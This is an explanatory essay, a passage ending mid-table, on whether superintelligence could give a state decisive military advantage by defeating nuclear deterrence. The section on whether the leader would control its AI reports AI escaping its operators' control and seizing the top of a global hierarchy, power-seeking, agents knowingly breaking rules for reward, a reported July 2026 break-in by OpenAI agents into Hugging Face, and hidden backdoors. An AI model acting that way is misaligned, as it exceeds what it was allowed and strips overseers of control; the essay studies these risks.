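# Would superintelligence give decisive military advantage? Nuclear deterrence and space weapons

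## How nuclear deterrence works and what superintelligence would be

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including weapons design, code-breaking and military planning. A state that built it well before any other might gain a large lead in military power. But nine states have nuclear weapons, and several of them could respond to an attack by destroying the attacker's cities. Since the early Cold War, that threat has limited what even much stronger states can do to nuclear-armed rivals. A decisive military advantage is the ability to defeat or disarm any rival without suffering unacceptable damage. Whether superintelligence would give a state this advantage depends mostly on whether the state could prevent, intercept or get around nuclear retaliation. Space weapons matter because missile defence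 might need interceptors in orbit, and because satellites detect launches, find targets and relay orders.

### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act. A state can deter by denial, convincing the opponent that an attack would fail, or by punishment, threatening harm that would outweigh any gain. Nuclear deterrence rests mostly on punishment, since no state has ever fielded a defence that could stop a large missile attack. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that armies once had to win before they could do their worst to the enemy's population, whereas a state with nuclear missiles can inflict that harm even while it is losing. Military victory therefore no longer protects the winning side from it.

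The threat works only if the weapons survive the attack. In the 1950s, many commentators assumed that a few hydrogen bombs would be enough. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the Americans had ten bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be folly. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the RAND analyst Wohlstetter (1958) replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter estimated that even if the bombers were kept at ten separate sites in extremely strong shelters, the chance of one surviving was about one in a million. He argued that deterrence depends on the ability to strike back after an attack, now called a second strike, and that the number of weapons held before the war is a poor measure of it. A second strike is secure if no first strike can prevent it.

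A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. A disarming first strike is a counterforce attack that leaves the victim unable to inflict unacceptable damage in return. Under mutual assured destruction, each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. This depends on hardware and procedures, and it ends if one side's forces become vulnerable.

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear. It must run stably in peacetime at a bearable cost, without accidents or false alarms; survive the attack; make and communicate the decision to retaliate; reach enemy territory; get through active defences such as fighters and anti-aircraft missiles; and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. An attacker who can reliably stop the whole force at any one hurdle has won. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000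 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways AI could help a country defeat a rival's deterrent: destroy the rival's whole arsenal, disable the networks that carry its launch orders, or build missile defences good enough that its threat loses credibility. These correspond to Wohlstetter's hurdles of survival, decision and active defences.

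Nuclear powers can still coerce each other when both have a secure second strike. Winter-Levy, drawing on Schelling and the political scientist Robert Jervis, describes their contests as depending more on a "balance of nerves" than on a balance of power. He points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over anything Russia cares about enough, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear use.

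### First-strike stability

Two states that both want peace can still end up at war because each fears that the other will strike first. The political scientist Horowitz (2026) describes first-strike stability in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* as a situation in which neither side feels pressure to launch a preemptive strike, even in a crisis. War is still possible under those conditions, but only if a state deliberately chooses it.

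A small calculation shows where the pressure comes from. Let $S$ be the damage a state expects if its enemy strikes first, $F$ the damage it expects from the enemy's retaliation if it strikes first itself, and $p$ the probability it gives to an enemy attack. Waiting costs $pS$ on average and striking costs $F$, so striking first looks better when

$$p > \frac{F}{S}.$$

Suppose $S$ is 100. If the enemy's forces are well protected, a first strike might cut the damage only to 90, and a government would have to be more than 90% sure of an attack to gain by striking first. If a first strike would cut the damage to 10, the government would need to be only just over 10% sure. Each side knows the other can make the same calculation, which raises $p$ for both. Schelling called this loop the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In *Surprise Attack and Disarmament* (1959), he concluded that weapons that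 can only hit cities are safer than weapons that can hit missiles, because they give neither side a reason to strike first.

The calculation leaves out politics, and real leaders may balk at killing millions whatever the estimate of $p$. It does explain why strategists worry about missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which carry several warheads that can each go to a different target. If two sides have 100 silo missiles each and an attacker needs two warheads per silo, an attacker with one warhead per missile uses its whole force to destroy 50 silos and has nothing left when it faces the other 50. With ten warheads per missile, it needs only 20 missiles to destroy all 100 silos. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, the annual survey of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), note that for this reason MIRVs put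 leaders under pressure to launch early in a crisis. A superintelligence that made one side's weapons easier to find would create the same pressure, even if nobody used it for an attack.

### How states protect their weapons

A silo is a hardened underground shaft with one missile inside. It shields the missile from anything except a very close hit, but it cannot move, and satellite images show where it is. Hardening therefore protects the missile less as enemy missiles become more accurate. States with silos also rely on being ready to launch their missiles before an attacker's warheads land. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on ballistic missiles at high alert. Nearly all are American or Russian, though China appears to be building the sensors for a similar posture.

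Russia and China also put intercontinental missiles on large trucks. The trucks have little armour against blast, so they rely on movement and concealment for protection. Crews can park them under netting, beneath a bridge or in a tunnel, and an attacker has to know where a truck is at the moment the warhead arrives. The United States has no such launchers. Winter-Levy says this is because Americans would not accept nuclear weapons on their highways, and Wohlstetter expected the same problem in 1958 with missile convoys on European roads.

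Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, a missile submarine can stay under for months, and its designers work to quiet everything from the propeller to the internal machinery. Britain relies on submarines alone for its nuclear force. It keeps at least one at sea at all times, carrying about 40 warheads by Kristensen and Korda's estimate, and that boat would be the hardest part of the force to hit in a surprise attack. Winter-Levy mentions as many as 200 warheads on a single submarine. An American boat usually carries roughly 80 to 100, on 20 missiles with an average of four or five warheads each. The difference would matter little to an attacker who missed one boat.

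Bombers are the most exposed when on the ground. They survive by scattering to many airfields or by taking off on warning, and unlike missiles they can turn back. Keeping them in the air is expensive. Wohlstetter found that many people believed a third of American bombers were in the air at any time, but the public record showed that they flew about 4% of the time. Dispersal is also expensive, since an extra base costs far more than the extra enemy weapon that destroys it.

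The United States, Russia and China each keep nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air, a mix known as a triad. A breakthrough in detecting submarines would not help find a truck-mounted missile hidden in a forest. But all these forces need someone to decide to launch and the order to get through, so command and control is the only target where a single successful attack might, in principle, disable every kind of weapon at once.

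### Arsenals and treaty limits in 2026

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world's military stockpiles held 9,745 warheads in January 2026, about 83% of them American or Russian. The table gives their estimates by state. "Deployed" warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces; the rest are in storage.

| State | Warheads in stockpile | Deployed | Land-based missile launchers | Submarine missile launchers | Aircraft with a nuclear role |
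|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 324 | 208 | 60 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 | 280 | 65 |
| China | 620 | 34 | 775 | 72 | 20 |
| France | 290 | 280 | none | 64 | 50 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | none | 64 | none |
| India | 190 | 12 | 88 | 16 | 48 |
| Pakistan | 170 | none | 126 | none | 36 |
| Israel | 90 | none | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| North Korea | 60 | none | no reliable total | none | none |

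The American and Russian launcher figures leave out shorter-range weapons, for which Russia alone has about 1,800 warheads. The submarine column includes boats in refit. China's 775 land-based launchers include 300 for an intermediate-range missile, only about a third of which have a nuclear role. The other 475 are for intercontinental missiles. That is more than either Russia or the United States has, but China has fewer warheads than its launchers could carry. Its 320 launchers for one type of silo-based missile, for example, have a total of about 150 warheads.

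Some of these states would be harder to disarm than others. Russia has hundreds of warheads at sea and hundreds more on alert on land. Pakistan stores its warheads apart from their launchers and has no working nuclear force at sea. A technology that could disarm Pakistan might fall far short against Russia, and a decisive advantage as defined above requires success against every rival. *Averting AI Armageddon* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) describes a shift from a two-power nuclear order to a more volatile three-power one as China builds up. An attacker would then have to plan against one major arsenal while the owner of another watches.

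No treaty now limits the size of any of these arsenals. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without binding caps for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and then also withheld the data the treaty required, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did too. President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, and China refused. The Kremlin also ruled out an informal extension, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin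 says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised talks on nuclear risks but set no timeline, and their statement did not mention a reduction agreement, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. Meanwhile the United States and Russia, the former treaty partners, could deploy more warheads without building any. Kristensen and Korda count about 400 stored US warheads for land-based missiles and about 810 Russian long-range warheads in reserve.

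### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, though definitions vary. Horowitz describes it as AI that can follow broad instructions and design its own subsidiary algorithms for new problems. He also warns that people tend to call "AI" whatever computers cannot yet do, as they did with chess until a machine won. An AGI might match a good missile engineer, while a superintelligence would outdo the best engineers, physicists, intelligence analysts and strategists. It would not itself be a weapon, and people or machines would still have to build whatever it designed.

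An intelligence explosion is one way to get from AGI to superintelligence quickly. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed it in 1965: a machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and so on. The speed would depend on whether each improvement speeds up research by more than the remaining problems get harder. If the problems got harder as fast as the machines got better, progress would continue without an explosion. If instead the first doubling of capability took a year, the next six months and the next three, and the pattern continued, all the doublings would in theory fit within two years. Shortages of chips, electricity and time for experiments would break the pattern at some unknown point.

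For deterrence, how fast AI improves may matter as much as how capable it becomes. Rivals can answer a slow improvement in submarine tracking with quieter submarines and decoys, but they may not have time if the improvement arrives within months. Lalwani and Winter-Levy generally doubt that AI will overturn deterrence, but Lalwani concedes that a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus".

By late 2026, AI systems had made strong gains in cyber operations and research tasks and were doing a growing share of AI research, but no superintelligence existed. Most uses of AI in nuclear forces are secret. Kristensen and Korda assume that these forces use AI mainly to support maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and not for high-risk work such as targeting and launch authority.

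### Why nobody can test the question

No experiment can settle whether superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence, because the technology does not exist and no state has ever tried to disarm a nuclear-armed rival. The nearest recent event was in May 2025, when India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions, but India used conventional weapons and both governments took care to keep the fighting conventional. Horowitz writes that researchers lack the evidence to assess empirically even today's AI in nuclear forces, because militaries have only begun to integrate it.

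The available evidence is indirect and varies in reliability. It comes from deterrence theory, Cold War history, physics, models of nuclear exchanges and the record of weapons programmes. Physical limits would also apply to a superintelligence, so the fact that seawater blocks radar is among the strongest evidence available, although it does not rule out finding submarines another way. The accuracy of exchange models depends on their inputs, and governments keep the important ones secret. This secrecy is growing. Britain no longer publishes its warhead numbers, and France announced in March 2026 that it would stop disclosing the size of its stockpile.

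Past weapons programmes mostly give reason to doubt promises about new weapons. Wohlstetter's colleagues reviewed early claims for missiles and aircraft and found large errors, almost all optimistic; the estimated cost of one missile rose from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957. Estimates are still too optimistic. Kristensen and Korda report that Sentinel, the next American silo missile, is at least four years late and about 81% over its original cost, and that Russia's Sarmat is more than eight years late. But human engineers and bureaucracies ran those programmes, and a superintelligence might do better.

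Errors in the other direction are rarer and harder to guard against. In 1956 the physicist Patrick Blackett, a Nobel laureate who had worked on military research during the war, wrote that it was fairly safe to disregard the possibility that some secret invention had changed the military picture. He also thought it unlikely that anyone could make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. Wohlstetter noted that within two years it was common knowledge that the missiles would carry hydrogen bombs.

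## What counts as a decisive military advantage

People who write about superintelligence use "decisive" for anything from winning a war to ruling the planet. Evidence that a state could win a war is often not evidence that it could rule the planet. A state whose drones could beat any army in the field would meet some of the definitions below but fall far short of others.

### Definitions, from world domination to a single war

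The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most demanding definition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other strengths large enough for complete world domination. He distinguished having this advantage from using it, as Katja Grace (2014) explains in *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary for an online reading group. An AI project might gain the advantage and might then use it to create what Bostrom calls a singleton.

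*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and has effective control over matters such as taxation and territory. A world republic formed by treaty would be a singleton created without conquest. A state could also have the means to dominate the world but never use them to create a singleton.

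Bostrom was thinking mainly of AI projects, which might be small. In a comment published with Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought that unlikely. A state that produced a quarter of the world's output would only have to triple its productivity to match everyone else combined, if theirs stood still. But the added wealth would not by itself stop other countries' missiles.

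*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) proposed a lower threshold for AI systems that turn against people. This "major strategic advantage" is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning serious global damage and at least ten million deaths. The larger nuclear powers could already do that much harm. Sotala notes that whoever controls a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with no more than human intelligence. The term is useful for judging how dangerous an AI is, but much less useful for predicting who would win a war.

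A decisive military advantage lies between Bostrom's term and Sotala's, because its holder must be able to beat any rival but need not govern anyone afterwards. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) say superintelligence would have to meet two conditions to provide one. It would have to bring a large and very fast gain in military capability, because rivals could keep pace with gradual progress or interfere once they saw where it was heading. The new capability would also have to undo existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones. Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would meet both conditions, because people who want the United States to race for it already believe this.

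Only the second condition is part of the definition, because an attacker that still expects to lose its cities does not have a decisive military advantage, however fast it got ahead. A slow lead that nobody managed to contest would be just as decisive as a fast one. Katzke and Futerman accept that this is possible but think it unlikely.

The definition rules out unacceptable damage to the attacker, but there is no agreed threshold for what is unacceptable. In the late 1960s the US defence secretary Robert McNamara held that the ability to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry would be enough to deter Moscow. Katzke and Futerman set the level far lower for the United States, which they think would not risk losing even one major city in a war with China. If an attacker could destroy or intercept 99% of Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads, about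 18 would still arrive. That damage might be acceptable by McNamara's standard, but not to a country unwilling to lose one major city.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage by whether they overturn nuclear deterrence. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the leading state's will. Only a strategic monopoly would be decisive against Russia. Subnuclear dominance might still be decisive against the more than 180 states that have no nuclear weapons, unless a nuclear ally protected them.

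Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND distinguishes two ways in which AGI could change the balance of power. The first is through "wonder weapons", which he described in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), drawn from a paper he wrote with Joel Predd. He told the senators that the sudden appearance of a decisive wonder weapon might bring a significant first-mover advantage (The Washington Times, 2025). NSI's summary of a talk Mitre gave, published under the same title (NSI, 2025), mentions advanced cyber capabilities and tools that accurately predict how complex situations will turn out.

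Mitre lists systemic shifts in power as a separate problem. OpenAI points out in a document on international security that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic change have often affected the global balance of power more than specific weapons have. This history is some reason to take such shifts more seriously than any single weapon. But a shift could make a state several times richer than its rivals and leave its cities just as exposed. The state would gain a decisive military advantage only if its wealth paid for something that stops retaliation.

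### Four historical cases

**The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs.** Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors who overwhelmed the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with a few hundred men, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. The Spaniards needed more than steel, guns and horses to win. The Aztecs drove them out of the city in 1520, inflicting heavy losses. Cortés returned with tens of thousands of indigenous allies, after smallpox had killed many of the defenders.

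The advantage was decisive for conquering the Aztec empire, but it belonged to a coalition helped by an epidemic. In the discussion under Grace's summary, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that this hardly weakens the analogy, because an AI trying to take over could also recruit local factions. A more serious problem with the comparison is that the Aztecs could not strike Spain, so the Spanish crown would not have lost a single city even if its forces in Mexico had been totally defeated.

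**The American nuclear monopoly.** From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. This is the closest precedent for sole possession of superintelligence, but the monopoly was weaker than it sounds. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, the stockpile contained nine bombs in mid-1946 and fifty in mid-1948, none of them assembled. In May 1949 a US military committee estimated that the planned atomic offensive would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. It did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and thought the Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe.

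The monopoly also gave Washington little power to coerce. Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The bomb may have helped to deter a Soviet attack on Western Europe, although historians cannot know whether Stalin wanted to launch one. The advantage over the Soviet Union was therefore probably not decisive for conquest and clearly not for dictating terms. It might have become decisive if the monopoly had lasted several more years and the United States had built a few hundred more bombs.

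Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the 1991 Gulf War in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) to show how much military advantage a technological lead can give. Iraq had one of the world's largest armies. A US-led coalition bombed it for more than five weeks and then drove it out of Kuwait in a ground campaign of about 100 hours. The war killed a few hundred coalition troops and many thousands of Iraqis.

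The coalition's military advantage over Iraq in 1991 was decisive for freeing Kuwait. The coalition did not try to take Baghdad, and Saddam Hussein ruled until the 2003 invasion. Troops then reached the capital within three weeks, but years of insurgency followed, so even a crushing battlefield lead did not make Iraq easy to govern. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and its missiles could not reach the United States.

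Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written hopefully of an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand. Katzke and Futerman warn that Russia and China would see this as a threat. But when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its nuclear arsenal was intact.

South Korea's economy is dozens of times larger than North Korea's, and the United States is richer still. Together they could almost certainly defeat the North's army, yet they have never tried to disarm the country by force. In 1994, twelve years before North Korea's first nuclear test, American officials considered bombing its main reactor site but did not. War already looked very destructive because North Korean artillery could hit Seoul. SIPRI estimates that North Korea now has about 60 warheads.

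The United States and South Korea are strong enough to make a North Korean invasion of the South hopeless, but their advantage has not been enough to remove the North's regime or its weapons. The case is an imperfect test of capability, because the United States may have held back partly out of concern about China, or because it never thought disarmament was worth even a small war. Still, a state with a decisive military advantage would have to be able to do to Russia what the United States has not attempted against North Korea, a much poorer country with a far smaller arsenal.

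### The argument in five premises

The claim that a leader in superintelligence could overpower every rival depends on a chain of premises:

1. One state gains a large lead in superintelligent AI, and the lead lasts.
2. The state turns this lead into weapons, sensors and defences that its forces can use in the field.
3. Those forces prevent nuclear retaliation, intercept it, or reach the state's goals by a route that makes it irrelevant.
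4. Rivals fail to stop the leader in time, whether by sabotaging its AI projects, stealing its secrets or protecting their own arsenals better.
5. The leader controls its AI and is willing to use the advantage.

Critics dispute different premises of the argument. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by the blogger pimpale, collects objections to the second: a new weapon may need physical experiments and a great deal of power, fit badly into existing forces, or fail on first use. The political scientist James Fearon doubts the third premise. In his contribution to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise a nuclear arsenal, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures.

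All five premises must be true for the argument to hold. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be 33%. But they are not independent, so multiplying separate estimates could mislead in either direction. A very fast advance in AI would lengthen the lead and give rivals less time to respond, which makes premises 1 and 4 more likely. It would also give the leader's own engineers less time to build and test weapons and to learn how to control the AI, which makes other premises less likely.

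Some people think no human can usefully judge premise 3. The political theorists Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh write that a superintelligence would have powers people have traditionally ascribed to gods. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) disagree. They think the most common mistake in debates about AI is to underestimate how much it could change, and the second most common is to assume an AI that can do anything. Assuming such an AI would make premise 3 true by definition.

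### Whether the leader would control its AI

People who favour a race give premise 5 less attention than the others. International relations scholars call relations between states anarchic, meaning that no authority stands above states. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a state with a decisive lead could replace this anarchy with a hierarchy. If the AI escaped control, however, it might end up at the top of that hierarchy, and the advantage would then belong to the AI rather than to the state that built it.

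In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues describe two groups that think superintelligence may arrive soon and would be powerful enough to overwhelm any opponent. The groups disagree mainly about whether its operators would keep control of it. Those who hold the "dominance doctrine" assume they will, and those who hold the "extinction doctrine" expect them to lose it. Some of the paper's authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, but the description fits both positions well.

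Katzke and Futerman argue that people who believe superintelligence would give a decisive advantage should worry more about controlling it. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the state that built it. To gain such a lead over every other military and AI, it would probably have to improve extremely fast. Methods that controlled a weaker version might then fail on a stronger one, and engineers would have little time to invent replacements. A race would make this worse by drawing money and people away from work on control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall.

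A state could use its AI to design weapons but keep them under human command, which would remove the most direct danger. The officers in charge would still depend on machines that no human fully understood. Katzke and Futerman also expect much of superintelligence's military value to come from its ability to act without human direction, so a government in a hurry would be under pressure to give it more control.

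Evidence on how likely this is remains limited. Rendall and his co-authors cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They also argue that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get reward, citing investigations of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Neither shows that a superintelligence would seize power. The researcher Rose Hadshar, whose review they quote, concluded in 2023 that it was hard to be extremely confident either way.

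Doubt about control might not stop a government from building superintelligence. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States estimates a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control and threaten human survival. It also estimates a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers a Chinese lead just as bad as loss of control. A government that cares only about national survival would then build it.

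Katzke and Futerman point out that even if the AI is obedient, the company, project leader or agency in charge of it would have the same advantage over its own country as over foreign ones, which would make a coup much easier. Amadori and colleagues add that a single engineer could hide a backdoor in the system. "The leader" in premise 5 might therefore be a faction whose aims differ from those of the state that paid for the project.

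### Why the United States held back

The American nuclear monopoly is the best-known case of a leader that did not fully use its advantage, even though some people urged it to. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Pimpale, citing the historian Marc Trachtenberg, notes that senior military officers also argued for preventive war, although the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise.

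When historians explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets had a bomb, they usually begin with doubt that an attack would have worked. Fifty unassembled bombs would not have enabled the United States to occupy the Soviet Union, and the Soviet army might have taken Western Europe in response. The American army had shrunk drastically after 1945, and few voters wanted another war. American intelligence also thought there was time. In 1948 it estimated that the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, about four years after the Soviets actually tested one.

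Moral objections counted as well. In NSC-68, a policy paper of April 1950, President Truman's advisers judged that an atomic attack alone would not make Moscow surrender and that Americans would generally find an unprovoked war unacceptable. Pimpale quotes Eisenhower as saying that there were not enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets. But Eisenhower became president in 1953, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb, so his remark is evidence about the decade after the American atomic monopoly, not about the monopoly.

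These reasons would not all apply to a leader in superintelligence. If premise 3 were true, the attack would work and the rival could not retaliate, so the main practical reasons for restraint would be gone. The moral reasons would remain, but they would be weaker if the leader could disarm a rival with few deaths. The monopoly years therefore show that a state may hold back from a bloody war with a doubtful outcome, but they are much weaker evidence of what it would do if it could win reliably and with few deaths.

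Secrecy could have the same effect. Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that a state can reveal and still use from those that work only while they are secret. The atomic bomb was of the first kind, so the United States could try to get its way through threats. Knowledge of a hidden flaw in a rival's launch network would be of the second kind, because the rival would fix the flaw once it learned of it. A state with only the second kind of capability cannot bargain with it openly and has to use it or risk losing it.

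Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* summarises Bostrom's view that many of the things that stop humans from exploiting a decisive advantage would not apply to an AI. Most people, for instance, would refuse to bet everything they own on a 50% chance of doubling it. An AI that valued each extra unit of resources equally would take the bet at any chance above 50%. Whether real systems would have such goals is unknown.

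Pimpale even includes "plausible political will" in the definition of a decisive advantage, reasoning that a weapon its owner would never use hardly counts. This makes sense for predicting what one government will do. It works badly for a rival deciding how to protect itself, since governments change and the next one may be more willing to use the weapon. Russia would have to prepare for what the United States could do, whatever it thought of the current president.

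### If deterrence survives, and if it fails

Goldstein and Salib argue that the outcome of an AGI race depends on whether nuclear deterrence survives. If it does, the winner will not rule the world. It could fight proxy wars more successfully and push its rivals out of contested regions, but it could not safely invade a country that could still destroy it. In that case, if the United States lost the race, it would no longer be able to police the globe but could still defend its own territory.

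If AGI does threaten deterrence, Goldstein and Salib expect everyone to be in greater danger, whoever wins. Countries that feared for their arsenals would take risky steps to protect them. They might let more people order a launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps stopping them. Either would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. If these measures failed anyway, the country leading in AGI could threaten nuclear attack without fear of reprisal and demand tribute or territory.

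The country in the lead would be in danger before it won. Its rivals would loosen their launch rules and set up dead hands, which can retaliate even if a country's leaders have been killed, and those missiles would be aimed at the leader of the race. A supporter of racing could argue that the winner would be safe once it had disarmed everyone else, and that may be true, but it would have to survive this period first.

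The two outcomes are also less separate than Goldstein and Salib make them. Deterrence could fail for one country and hold for another. A country able to disarm North Korea or Pakistan might still be unable to disarm Russia, which would give it a great deal of power over small nuclear states but little more than before over the largest one. Governments also may not know which situation they are in. Russia's leaders could be pushed to launch early if they believed their submarines were no longer hidden, even if they were wrong. The danger in the second outcome could therefore arrive while deterrence was still working.

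## From a lead in AI to a lead in weapons

Software written by a superintelligence could go into use within hours, but missiles, satellites and submarines take years to build. *Superpowers and AGI* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) argues that a state with AGI would not automatically become dominant. The state would have to find specific valuable tasks that AGI did more cheaply than other methods, and it might sometimes be unable to turn AGI into power. Even when it could, doing so would take time, which rivals could use to respond.

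### From an idea to a trained force

Design can be a small part of the work, as the Covid-19 vaccines show. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health finalised the design of their vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised it in December. Testing and manufacturing took nearly all of the eleven months in between, even with emergency funding.

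Suppose a state wants a new interceptor missile. AI could speed up the research by reviewing past work, running simulations and proposing materials. But as Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, even an infinitely capable AI would stop speeding up a programme once it had to wait for people to run experiments. This is a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes in which only some parts get faster. If AI speeds up a fraction $f$ of the work by a factor of $k$, the whole project speeds up by

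$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/k}.$$

If experiments take up a fifth of the project's time and AI cuts the time for everything else to zero, the project runs at most five times as fast. By the same formula, AI can do a large share of the work and speed it up only modestly. If AI systems did a quarter of AI research instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would go only a third faster. They would have to do half of it instantly to double the pace.

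AI could probably speed up detailed design more than any other step, because drawings, circuit layouts and guidance software are all information. Pimpale notes that current systems are still poor at physical reasoning, but he blames a lack of training data and expects AI companies to fix it once doing so is profitable. Building prototypes is slower because machinists have to cut the parts, solid rocket propellant has to cure for days, and suppliers have queues. AI could help there mainly by getting the design right in fewer attempts.

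Testing is harder to shorten, especially for a state that will stake its cities on the result. If engineers had only the results of test firings to go on, they would need 29 successes in a row to be 95% confident that a missile works at least nine times in ten. To be equally confident that it works at least 99 times in 100, they would need 299. Good simulations and tests of individual parts reduce these numbers, but only as far as the government trusts the simulations.

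Then the state needs factories, machine tools, electricity, and explosives plants spaced apart for safety. AI could plan new factories and get more output from existing ones. The state also needs people. Inkstick's *It's Our Move* gives the example of the American brigade that operated 108 Pershing II missiles in Germany in the 1980s with 6,315 soldiers, about 58 per missile. AI could take over much of the planning and paperwork, but only robots could replace the guards, drivers and mechanics.

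An urgent programme can overlap these steps. The US Navy decided to build the Polaris missile in 1956 and began the first submarine patrol with it in 1960. Recent programmes have often been slower. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in October 2001, and the first squadron was ready for operations in July 2015. The Space Development Agency, which buys small military satellites in batches to save time, awarded contracts for its first operational batch in February 2022 and launched the first of those satellites in September 2025. The Trump administration estimates that Golden Dome, its planned national missile defence, will take three years, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls that generous.

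AI would have saved more time on some of these than on others. Software problems and redesign caused much of the F-35's delay, and AI might have shortened both. The satellites were late largely because suppliers delivered parts late. Better planning might have helped with that but would not have solved it.

### How long the lead would have to be

A short lead in AI could in principle become a long lead in military technology. Suppose the leader's AI makes military research $s$ times faster, and a rival gets an equally good AI $L$ years later. During its lead, the leader does research that would have taken $L \times s$ years at the old pace. If research is ten times faster, a six-month lead yields five years' worth.

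But the leader gains nothing from the five years of research unless it fields the weapons before the rival fields a counter. Let $R$ be the research the weapon needs, in years at the old pace, and $B$ the time to test, build and deploy it. Let $r$ and $b$ be the same quantities for the rival's counter. If the rival starts only when it gets its own AI, the leader's weapon arrives first when

$$\frac{R}{s} + B < L + \frac{r}{s} + b.$$

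The counter might be easier to develop than the weapon. For example, the rival might respond to a system for finding mobile missiles with decoys and more launchers. In the table, the weapon is assumed to need five years of research at the old pace, and the counter is assumed to need one year of research and one year to build.

| Lead | Research speed | Old-pace research during the lead | Weapon's build time | Weapon ready | Counter ready | Who is first |
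|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2× | 1 year | 3 years | year 5.5 | year 2.0 | rival, by 3.5 years |
| 6 months | 10× | 5 years | 3 years | year 3.5 | year 1.6 | rival, by 1.9 years |
| 6 months | 100× | 50 years | 3 years | year 3.1 | year 1.5 | rival, by 1.5 years |
| 2 years | 10× | 20 years | 3 years | year 3.5 | year 3.1 | rival, by 0.4 years |
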